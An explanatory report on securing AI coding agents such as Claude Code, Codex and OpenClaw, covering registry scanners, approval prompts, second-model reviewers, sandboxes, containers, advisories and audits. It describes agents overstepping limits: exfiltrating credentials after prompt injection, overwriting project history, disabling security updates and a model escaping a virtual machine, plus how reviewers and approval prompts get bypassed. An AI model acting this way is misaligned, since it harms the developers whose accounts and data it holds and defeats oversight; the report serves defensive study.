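ClawHub (2026) notes on an audit page that ClawScan does not run the skill. A clean result therefore covers the files the scanners read, in the version they received. If the author publishes a new version, the old result does not cover the changes. ClawHub can hold a new upload until its review finishes, but a registry that takes skills directly from an author's repository may serve changed files before anyone has scanned them. Pinning keeps a user on the version the registry checked.

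A clean scan result also doesn't cover a program that the skill tells its user to download from elsewhere. If an attacker replaced that program, a daily rescan would still find the same harmless-looking skill files. Downloading the program during the scan would help only partly, because a later user might get a different copy from the one scanned.

Scanners can miss such a skill even when the instructions are in plain view. ClawHub gave a "Pass" to one of the two TradingView skills that Unit 42 found in May, although the skill used a false prerequisite, a trick known since February. Another skill, which installed known Mac malware, still had a clean VirusTotal result in mid-May, two months after the security company JFrog publicly described it. Unit 42 reported only five skills that got through, so its findings don't show how often this happens.

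Yang and colleagues found 92 such mistakes in which skill-vetter detected malicious instructions but passed the skill because its own files contained no harmful program. By that reasoning, most skills in the February campaign would pass. A safer scanner would report that it could not check a program outside the skill's files, and would leave the skill unapproved until someone had checked it. Similarly, ClawHub already rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, which A.I.G can't read.

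When OpenClaw's maintainers announced the VirusTotal partnership, they warned that scanning would miss some harmful instructions written in ordinary language, and added: "Security is defense in depth. This is one layer. More are coming." Koc and colleagues also argue for using several kinds of checks. They consider running a skill in a sandbox and watching what it does to be the most accurate test, but expensive to apply to a whole registry.

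This is a reasonable defence of an imperfect scanner, and ClawHub has since added more scanners. But OpenClaw goes further in its description of its ClawScan software, citing Koc and colleagues as having found that several scanners and a judge work better than any single scanner. Koc and colleagues measured how often the scanners disagreed and published no human labels, so their study can't show which arrangement is more accurate. They suggest having people label the disputed skills in a later version of the dataset, which would allow that comparison.

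## Approval prompts, sandboxes and separate accounts

When a malicious skill gets past a registry's scanners, the user can still limit what the agent does with it. The user can require the agent to ask before it acts, restrict it to a list of commands, or have a second model review its actions. The user can also confine the agent to part of a machine or give it a separate account. Different mechanisms enforce these limits, which affects what happens when the model has been misled.

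| Limit | What enforces it | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking before each action | The harness asks and the user decides | A harmful command that the user reads and recognises | Commands that look routine, and users who have stopped reading |
| List of allowed commands | The harness, by comparing text | Commands that are not on the list | Harm done through a command on the list |
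| Approval by a second model | That model's judgment | Actions that clearly go beyond the user's request | Misjudged actions and actions that skip the check |
| Operating-system sandbox | The operating system | Changes outside certain folders and connections to unapproved addresses | Damage inside those folders, and tools that run outside the sandbox |
| Container or spare machine | Container or virtual-machine software, or separate hardware | Access to the rest of the developer's computer | Misuse of the files and accounts the user brings in |
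| Separate account with narrow, short-lived credentials | The service that issued the credentials | Actions the account does not permit | Misuse of the permissions it does have |

When an approval prompt, a list or a second model decides whether an action can run, one wrong decision lets it run with the agent's inherited authority. A sandbox, a container or a restricted account still limits the agent even if the model fully follows an attacker's instructions. None of these limits applies to a command that the user types into a terminal, as happened with the fake stock-data skill on ClawHub.

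### What the tools allow by default

Claude Code originally asked the user before most edits, commands and network connections, and it can still do so in what Anthropic now calls Manual mode. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for individual and team plans from August 14. According to Anthropic, version 2.1.283 and later start in auto mode on every plan, in the terminal and in VS Code, unless the user or their organisation has chosen otherwise. Another mode, bypassPermissions, skips nearly all checks.

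Claude Code also has a sandbox for the commands it runs, but Anthropic leaves it off by default. According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, where they have no network access and can change files only in the project folder and temporary folders. Codex asks the user when it needs to go beyond these limits. OpenAI recommends read-only access in folders without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo.

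| Tool | Who approves actions | Sandbox for commands | Network access for commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, from version 2.1.283 | A second model | Off | If the second model allows it |
| Codex, June 2026 | The user, for actions beyond the sandbox | On | Off |
| OpenClaw 2.0 with one trusted owner | Nobody | Off | Unrestricted |

The tools' default settings therefore protect developers quite differently. If Claude Code's second model wrongly approves a command, that command can reach everything the developer's account can. In Codex, most commands don't need approval, because the sandbox already limits them.

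### What habitual acceptance does to a prompt

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. These high rates don't show that users are careless, because if 99 out of 100 commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The protection that prompts provide depends on how often users reject the dangerous commands.

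Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in approval prompts, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester accepted it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

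That last figure is close to the 3% of ordinary prompts that Claude Code's users reject. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but it suggests that users barely distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones by the later prompts. If each attack needs one approval, 83 of 100 would succeed at a rejection rate of 17%, and 95 would succeed at 5%. At the 5% rate, a user who has answered 50 prompts is hardly safer than one who turned them off.

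The real drop from fatigue may be smaller, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own files at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were meant to look dangerous. An attacker would try to make the request look ordinary, as Forever Security did in its test of Cursor.

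People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many probably just want a different design, so this figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it does show that they read the plans. The title of *The human in the loop illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, is therefore too sweeping. Asking users about a few important steps could still work, even though asking them about a hundred commands does not.

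Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. Relying on interruptions rather than approvals makes sense when an agent is slowly heading toward a bad design, but it is much less useful against theft, because the agent can send out an access key before the user can interrupt it.

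### Lists of allowed commands

To avoid approving the same test command repeatedly, a developer can add it to a list of commands that the harness runs without asking. OpenAI's Codex has similar rules, which let users allow or forbid commands outside the sandbox based on how they begin, or have Codex ask each time.

The harness compares the text of a command with the list of allowed commands, but the text doesn't always show what the command will do. A project's test command runs whatever code is in the tests, and the agent may have just edited them. Permission to run Python is broader still, because a Python program can do almost anything its user can.

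Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without a prompt. It says 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a whole programming language or something equivalent. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. Either way, many people who appear to have a list of allowed commands have in practice turned off most of their prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts altogether.

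Claude Code suspends these very broad rules in auto mode, so the commands still go to the second model. Narrow rules stay in force. Users can also write rules that block an action, and these apply in every mode.

A strict list of allowed commands suits automated jobs better than everyday work. Claude Code's dontAsk mode, for example, refuses anything it would otherwise have asked about. An automated build usually needs the same few commands each time, so its owner can list them in advance. A developer exploring an unfamiliar project doesn't yet know which commands the work will need.

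### A second model as the reviewer

The second model in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take. Anthropic removes most of the rest, including web pages and the agent's own explanations, so an attacker's text can't reach the second model directly, and neither can a misled agent's arguments for its actions. A separate check scans incoming material for prompt injection and warns the agent if it finds any.

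The review has two stages. A quick check, set to block when in doubt, handles every action that needs review. If it objects, the model looks again and reasons more carefully. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. It also let more harmful actions through. Anthropic's two articles on auto mode give these results for the whole process:

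| Test | Cases | Wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what an employee had asked for | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send out data | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 1,053 | Allowed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not given | Allowed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

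The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday accidents because the agent had really attempted these actions. But it reflects only about nine mistakes in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the mistakes that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer accepted this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

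Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. This is strong evidence that auto mode reviews commands better than an inattentive person, though Anthropic paid for the study and benefits if users let its agent work for longer. The study doesn't show that auto mode does better than a careful person, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

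Its evidence from real use is weaker because users chose their own approval modes, perhaps for different kinds of work, and another model graded the harm. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had few attacks left to block. The Codex results are probably better evidence of the value of the added layers. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, Codex's equivalent of auto mode. Auto-review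 also keeps the sandbox, so the drop can't be attributed to the second model alone. OpenAI has since released a new version, and the test left out both companies' own browser safeguards.

Auto-review handles only requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as a request to leave the sandbox. OpenAI calls it a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant" and leaves it off by default.

Claude Code's harness approves most edits inside the project folder without sending them to the second model, on the assumption that developers can inspect and undo them. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an early outside test with 128 tasks in running software systems, in which auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many of the risky changes were file edits that skipped the second model's review. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so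 the 81% is not a rate for normal work. But the test does show that an edit inside the project can have effects far outside it, for example if the file controls a live server.

The second model also relies on what the user has said. If a user writes "don't push", it blocks attempts to publish code, but Anthropic warns that this can stop working once the harness shortens the conversation and drops the message. Yue's email agent lost her instruction in this way. A rule in the settings that blocks the action would have stayed in effect.

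An attacker can exploit the same reliance by persuading the user to give the agent a harmful request. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 runs of the prompt, Claude read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them out. Anthropic concludes that a reviewer checking for departures from the user's wishes would have found none, because the user had typed the request. Blocking the outgoing connection or storing the credentials where the agent could not read them would have prevented the theft.

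### Sandboxes on the developer's machine

On Mac and Linux, Claude Code's sandbox restricts each command, and any program the command starts, using controls that are part of the operating system or work closely with it. Sandboxed commands can normally change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder, and they need approval before connecting to a new internet address.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced the number of prompts by 84% in the company's own use. If every command would otherwise have caused a prompt, a developer would reach the fiftieth prompt after about 310 commands instead of 50. Developers might then pay more attention to the remaining prompts, though Anthropic has not published a test of this. The reduction could be smaller elsewhere, since Anthropic's employees may have needed fewer outside connections than other developers.

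Anthropic explains that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Without the network limit, an agent could send out the developer's SSH keys. Without the file limit, it could change the system to give itself network access.

The same article overstates the protection from sandboxing when it claims that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated". The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that sandboxed commands could by default still read SSH keys and cloud credentials anywhere on the machine. Only the network limit then kept them from an attacker. Users should make such files unreadable in the settings, because one approved connection might be enough to leak them. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Codex profiles that set file and network limits together for a particular kind of task.

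Approving an address can also be risky. Anthropic now treats approval as permission to use everything that the service at that address offers. For example, a site where the agent downloads code may also accept uploads.

Claude Code's sandbox covers commands but not its built-in file and web tools, local MCP servers or hooks. A developer who turns on the sandbox and then adds a stranger's local MCP server gives that program full access to the account. Anthropic notes that the sandbox works on Windows only if Claude Code runs inside Microsoft's Linux environment. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, but a setting can make it exit instead. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside, unless another setting forbids such retries.

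Sandboxes have had security flaws of their own, so they need to be updated promptly, like any other software. A sandboxed agent can still do harm, mostly inside the project folder, which it needs access to for its work. It can delete files there or write bad code, and that code gets the developer's full permissions if the developer later runs it outside the sandbox.

### Containers, spare machines and separate accounts

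Running the whole agent in a container puts its file tools, hooks and MCP servers behind the same boundary as its commands. A virtual machine, which imitates a complete computer, isolates them more because it has its own operating system. Anthropic uses one for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, whose users often can't judge whether a command is safe. Users choose a folder to share with the virtual machine.

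This separation takes more effort to set up and can interfere with other protections. Companies often use security software to monitor employees' computers, but it can't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, which helps an investigation but doesn't replace live monitoring.

Sims, in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life*, advises running OpenClaw on a dedicated device or virtual machine. Sophos, in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, considers it safe only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. Sophos sells security software, but its condition addresses a real weakness of spare machines. Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini, which didn't protect her inbox because the agent was logged in to her account. The drawback of Sophos's advice is that an assistant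 without sensitive data can't manage anyone's mail.

A separate account can avoid this dilemma. The agent gets its own login with access to one project or one mailbox, and the service blocks access to anything else. The log shows the agent's actions under its own name instead of the user's. If something goes wrong, the owner can cancel the agent's access without changing any other passwords.

Anthropic does something similar for Claude Code sessions in its cloud. The developer's real GitHub token stays outside the virtual machine, and the agent receives a limited credential. A program between the agent and GitHub checks each request, including that the agent pushes only to the branch chosen for the session. An attacker who took over the agent could still put malicious code on that branch but could not take the real token. In Codex's cloud version, OpenAI makes secrets available while the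 environment is being set up and removes them before the agent starts.

A stolen credential is useful for less time if it expires quickly, which would have helped in the Cursor breach. Quick expiry does little against a thief who acts at once, since copying a repository may take only minutes. Narrow permissions matter more in that case, but the service has to offer them. If it offers only full access, the user must choose between that and no access.

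### OpenClaw 2.0 and NanoClaw

The Register, a technology news site, covered OpenClaw's August release under the headline "OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire". ClawBeat's summary of the article (2026), which has the same title, lists two main weaknesses. The new version has a sandbox for untrusted code but leaves it off by default, and its protected store for passwords and keys does not encrypt what it saves.

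The default sandbox setting is the more serious of the two. An owner who doesn't know about the sandbox won't turn it on, and version 2.0 was designed to attract people with less technical experience. When OpenClaw was called Moltbot, it had an optional sandbox. Auth0, which sells login software, recommended turning it on as the first step in securing the agent and said this took only a couple of lines in the configuration file. That is easy for a developer, but many of the people who queued in Shenzhen for help installing OpenClaw probably wouldn't have known the file existed.

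Encrypting the stored secrets and keeping the decryption key elsewhere would help against an infostealer that only copies files, like the one Hudson Rock described. It would help less against a program that runs under the owner's account and can read the secrets the same way the agent does.

OpenClaw's priorities for version 2.0 were easier installation and a new browser app, according to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026). That probably helps explain why the sandbox is off by default, since a sandbox can require extra software and stop the agent from doing some of the jobs people install it for. The agent still reads web pages and mail written by strangers, so the developers' assumption of a single trusted owner doesn't address the risk from that text.

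Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that version 2.0 also added shared cloud sessions. Users who don't trust each other still need separate gateways.

NanoClaw, an alternative to OpenClaw, runs its agents in containers by default. An agent in a container can normally access only the folders that someone has shared with it, so a bad command would not automatically reach the owner's SSH keys or browser data. This is a safer default for the owner's computer, but it can't protect accounts that the owner connects to the agent.

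### One poisoned page, four arrangements

Suppose a developer asks an agent to connect a program to a payment company's service by following a guide on the web. An attacker has hidden instructions in the guide for the agent to collect credentials and add a harmful change to the code. We assume that the model follows these instructions and that the developer's machine holds the usual keys and logged-in accounts.

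In the sandbox case, the harness has already fetched the page, and the agent has no other tool that can reach the internet. The container has ordinary internet access but holds only a copy of the project, a model provider login that the developer can cancel, and a read-only token for the team's repository.

| Arrangement | Worst outcome | Lost usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full access | The attacker gets the developer's keys, and the agent deletes files and publishes harmful code under the developer's name | None |
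| Approval prompts | The same, if the developer approves the wrong requests | The agent has to wait for answers and can't work unattended |
| Sandbox without network access | The agent ruins the project folder or leaves harmful code there, which the developer later runs or publishes | The agent can't download packages or test the connection to the payment company |
| Container with a read-only token | The attacker gets the team's source code and the credentials in the container, and the developer may accept harmful code from the agent | The developer has to publish the changes, and the agent can't use other programs or accounts on the laptop |

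Approval prompts reduce the chance of the worst outcome, but not the damage it would do. How much they help depends on how carefully the developer checks each request, and a request to approve the payment company's supposed setup program would probably look normal during this job.

The sandbox protects secrets better than the container does, because nothing inside it can connect to the attacker. The agent could still copy a key into one of the project's files, and the developer might publish it by mistake. The container keeps the laptop's keys entirely out of the agent's reach but lets the source code leak. That leak could be the worst part of the attack for a company whose code is secret, but it would hardly matter for an open-source project, so the container would be the better choice there.

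The developer could combine the two by allowing the container to connect only to the repository, the model provider and the payment company's test service. The agent could then do most of the job, and the attacker would have far fewer ways to receive anything. The code that the agent hands back could still contain the harmful change, so the developer has to read the changes before running them on the laptop or publishing them. This review replaces dozens of small decisions during the job with one larger decision at the end.

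## How researchers, maintainers and commentators judge the tools

OpenClaw's developers often disagree with the researchers who test it about who has permission to give it commands. Security researchers would call it a serious flaw if a stranger could make a word processor run commands on its owner's computer. But people install OpenClaw to run commands, often in response to messages, so the same result may be a flaw or intended behavior, depending on whether the person who gave the command had permission.

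### What OpenClaw's developers promise to prevent

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that everyone who shares a gateway trusts everyone else, and it treats anyone who can change the gateway's configuration files as a trusted operator. By default, an agent running outside the sandbox can read the transcripts of every other session on the gateway, including other people's. The developers don't consider this a vulnerability.

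They also take no action on reports of prompt injection unless the attack gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. Under OpenClaw's security policy, the same applies to a harmful plugin that the owner chose to install and trust. The reporter has to show that the plugin broke through a barrier, not just that it read files or ran commands.

If an agent reads a stranger's email and sends the owner's files to that stranger, the owner would call it theft. But the developers would probably close a report of the incident if the agent had permission to read mail and send files. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, lists instructions planted in search results, messages and skills among the ways to attack OpenClaw. This is compatible with the developers' position, because MITRE records what attackers can do, while the developers state what they have undertaken to prevent.

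The developers have a good argument for their rule. A vulnerability report normally leads to a new version that fixes the flaw, but no version of OpenClaw can fix prompt injection while models remain vulnerable to it. An advisory about it would stay open indefinitely, with no fixed version for users to install. The developers instead advise owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to assume that someone will manipulate the model.

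The weakness of this approach is that owners have to set most of the limits themselves. The developers recommend sandboxing and separate machines when a strong boundary is needed, but by default OpenClaw runs commands without an approval prompt or a sandbox. So a security report can be invalid under the trust model and still describe something that will harm many users.

### The dispute over critical reports

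In a post on OpenClaw's website, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger complained that the most alarming reports were the least reliable. The post gives GitHub's figures for January 10 to April 30, 2026:

| Reports | Received | Published as advisories | Closed as invalid | Share closed as invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,309 | 535 | 746 | 57% |
| Rated critical | 109 | 14 | 95 | 87% |

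Steinberger's examples of invalid reports include "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs from a distance). Other people reported that someone who already has the access token can do harm, which is true of any password.

Maintainers of other projects have had similar trouble. Steinberger notes that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in January after receiving too many that were plausible but worthless. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, explains in *Introducing Patch the Planet* that language models rate everything as critical unless given guidance. A maintainer quoted in the firm's *From the maintainers* finds that AI-written reports are usually right about the bug but "almost always wrong about the security model". Both pages promote the firm's own work, but they support Steinberger's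 account.

The developers both wrote the rules and applied them, so the 87% shows how often they disagreed with reporters and is not a neutral measure. Some of the 95 closed reports may describe real dangers that are the owner's responsibility under the trust model, but outsiders can't easily check because GitHub does not normally make closed reports public. The developers still accepted 14 critical reports as valid, or about one every eight days.

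Steinberger also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says the researchers ran the software with administrator rights, disabled guardrails, broad command access and no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. His complaint is fair about the administrator rights and guardrails, but broad command access and no sandbox are the defaults for a single trusted owner, so the setup was closer to an ordinary installation than he suggests.

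### Flaws that crossed the stated boundary

Many of the published flaws broke the developers' own rules. ClawJacked, for example, let a web page get past the gateway's login. A less obvious flaw involved the tool that lets an agent change the gateway's settings.

OpenClaw's developers kept a list of settings that the model was not allowed to change, but they didn't always update it when they added new settings. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), a misled model could therefore change how commands ran or where the gateway sent credentials, and the changes would survive a restart. Version 2026.4.23 replaced this list with a short list of settings the model may change, so it can no longer change a setting that the developers forgot to list.

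An attack on this flaw could begin with prompt injection, which the developers don't count as a vulnerability by itself. They still rated the flaw as high severity because their security model does not treat the language model as trusted. It is reasonable to accept the misuse of permissions the owner granted as a risk of using the agent, but to call it a software flaw when planted text can give the agent a permission the owner withheld.

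GitLab's advisory database lists other accepted flaws. In one, any Slack user who could message the agent directly could run privileged commands if the owner had opened direct messages to everyone. In another, agents exposed transcripts to other users in shared, less trusted environments. The current trust model treats a very similar exposure as expected behaviour, so the distinction between flaws and expected behaviour does not seem to have been entirely clear or constant.

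### A taxonomy of 470 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues analysed the fake yahoofinance skill. They also classified 470 OpenClaw advisories from January 31 to April 15, 2026, by attack surface (the part of the system that an attacker can reach).

| Attack surface | Advisories | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming chat messages | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for allowed commands | 77 | 16.4% |
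| Tools the agent can call | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text in the model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Operating system, model provider and communication between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The researchers also divide an attack into six stages: getting in, manipulating what the model reads, running code, obtaining credentials, gaining permissions and doing damage. Five of these come from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers. They added the second because an attacker can change an agent's behaviour through text alone, before running any code.

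Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of the flaws to one design decision, letting each part of OpenClaw do its own security checks. OpenClaw has separate connectors for 15 chat services, and 13 advisories describe connectors that recognised approved senders by a name the sender could change. On Nextcloud Talk, a stranger could change their display name to match an approved user's ID and give the agent orders. The Telegram connector had an automated test to confirm that it recognised approved senders by username. The fix reversed the test, which now confirms that messages relying on a username match are blocked. The researchers argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws.

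Separate checks can also fail in combination. In one case, an agent's tool could connect to any gateway address and would send its access token there. An attacker who received the token could then use it to rewrite the list of approved commands. The researchers call this a complete "unauthenticated" route to running code, but the attacker first had to influence the agent and later reach the real gateway. The developers have fixed the flaw at each step.

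Only 2.3% of the advisories concern the model's context, partly because the developers' trust model excludes reports of prompt injection alone, so the low figure doesn't mean that prompt injection is rare. The paper's overview covers all 470 advisories, but much of its detailed analysis still uses the 190 that the researchers had in February, including 40 for the gateway instead of 121.

### The Trail of Bits audit

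In September 2026 OpenClaw's developers published the results of an audit by Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the developers' account, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The developers fixed all the problems that required action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS (long-term support).

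Limits on permissions were repeatedly lost between steps. An agent may pass part of a request to a helper agent or schedule it for later, and any restriction on the person who asked has to go with it. Otherwise, a colleague with read-only access could ask for a nightly report, and the scheduled job might run with the owner's full permissions. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, scheduled and delegated work now keeps the policy it started under.

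The software also checked one thing and then acted on another. For example, an owner might approve a script that somebody changes before the agent runs it. Plugin4Shell and two of the Claw Chain flaws involved the same kind of mistake. OpenClaw now checks that a script still matches what the owner reviewed, but this does not cover other programs that the script loads. The auditors also found that OpenClaw sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule written for one name can miss another.

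Access could also continue after the owner had revoked it. A program that checks permission only at the start of a long job will keep working after the permission is gone. In version 2026.8.1, removing a device from the gateway also ends its old access. Withdrawing a standing approval for a recurring job takes effect the next time the job starts a command, so a command already running can apparently finish.

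The audit was not fully independent of the project's supporters. It was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits. OpenAI employs Steinberger and helps fund the OpenClaw Foundation. These ties do not show that the auditors were lenient, and the 24 flaws they listed reflect poorly on the project.

The audit's method probably limits what its result can show more than its funding does. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that engineers reproduce each finding, check it against the project's own documentation and threat model, and reassess its severity before the maintainers see it. This spares maintainers the kind of report Steinberger complained about. But it also means the auditors worked largely within OpenClaw's trust model, so the lack of critical findings doesn't show whether leaving the sandbox off by default is a good idea.

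### Six versions of OpenClaw compared

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, tested OpenClaw and five Chinese products based on it. The researchers, from Xidian University and the telecom company China Unicom, wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories that follow the usual stages of a break-in. The early categories cover reconnaissance and discovery, such as listing a computer's network connections. Later ones include stealing credentials, moving to other machines and destroying files.

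An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the risky task. The last column below leaves out the reconnaissance and discovery cases. It is based on success counts calculated from the paper's percentages for each category.

| Agent | Maker | Attack success, all categories | Without reconnaissance and discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | 16.0% | 7.4% |
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw project | 19.4% | 8.6% |
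| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | 29.6% | 19.8% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | 40.8% | 30.9% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | 49.5% | 41.4% |
| QClaw | Tencent | 54.9% | 46.3% |

The last column matters because 26 of the 40 successful attacks on OpenClaw were reconnaissance or discovery. System administrators give such commands every day, and under OpenClaw's trust model an agent that follows them for its owner is working correctly. Without these attacks, the order stays the same, but QClaw's rate is more than five times OpenClaw's instead of less than three times.

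The table can't be used to rank the products' own software, because the agents used different language models. OpenClaw ran on GPT-5.4 mini, QClaw on Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw on GLM-4.6V. A second test allows a fairer comparison because it ran OpenClaw on Kimi-K2.5, the model that KimiClaw uses. Attempts to move to other machines succeeded in 1 of 12 cases (8.33%) in OpenClaw and 8 of 12 (66.67%) in KimiClaw. The difference is large even for so few cases, and the researchers attribute it to KimiClaw's more permissive software.

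The choice of model also greatly affects how safe an OpenClaw installation is. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested six models in OpenClaw without extra protection. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest defence rate, at 83.0%, while the worst model's rate was about 17%.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites both studies but gives 17% as the average defence rate in the second. That cannot be the average for the six models if their rates ranged from 17% to 83%, so the figure must describe something narrower, perhaps the worst model. Wang, Ba and colleagues call for standard benchmarks and public collections of attacks, which would make such results easier to compare.

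### Why flaw counts do not rank tools

A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws. The number of CVEs an agent has depends heavily on how many people have looked for flaws in it and what they gain by reporting them, so it is an unreliable way to compare agents.

In February the security company AISLE announced that its AI system had found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. The title of Fort's announcement, *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, shows that such reports also serve as advertising. Suwansathit and colleagues count 150 new advisories from February 17 to 28. Most of these flaws probably existed already and were reported then because more people had started looking.

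Counts also depend on how people divide up the flaws. The mistake about changeable names produced 13 advisories because it appeared in several connectors, whereas a program with one shared connector might have had only one advisory. Some flaws affect very few users. For example, the first of 31 entries in Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in OpenClaw* (2026) applies only to people who changed a particular setting.

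A low count of published vulnerabilities can mean that a product is safe, that it is little known, or that its maker keeps the code private and fixes flaws without publishing them. Trail of Bits lists 2,055 issues in 72 projects under Patch the Planet, or about 29 per project. OpenClaw's 24 confirmed vulnerabilities are close to that average, but the comparison is of little use because the projects differ in size and the total may include minor issues.

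The biggest omission from CVE counts is risk that nobody classifies as a flaw. An agent with full access to its owner's files could have no CVEs and still send those files to a stranger after reading a web page. A developer choosing an agent would learn more from its default permissions, how quickly its makers fix serious flaws, and whether users can easily install those fixes.

### Advice from governments and experts

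On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents from cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is mainly for organisations, especially in critical infrastructure and defence, but much of it also applies to a developer's laptop.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping tasks that have little value. A script that renames files, for example, does not need a language model and can't follow instructions in a file it reads. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks as suitable for agents. A script could often do those tasks too, so there may be rather little work for which an agent is both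 safe and necessary.

*US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agencies group the risks into five categories: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. In one of their examples, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes their advice to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For a developer, that could mean letting an agent propose changes on a separate branch instead of publishing them directly.

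Security experts disagree mainly about where an agent should run. The most cautious advice, which Microsoft's Defender team gave for OpenClaw, is to keep the agent off any machine with work credentials, because it would inherit the authority those credentials carry. That advice is sensible for OpenClaw with its default settings but harder to apply to coding agents, which often need some access to an employer's code.

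Others would allow agents only if they run in isolation. This limits the damage without relying on the model, but a sufficiently capable agent may escape. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in security work, to escape from a virtual machine of the kind used to contain agents, and it got out three times. The third time, it found and combined three previously unknown flaws. Because the model was following instructions, the test does not show that an ordinary coding agent would try to escape. It does suggest keeping valuable credentials off the host computer as well as out of the virtual machine.

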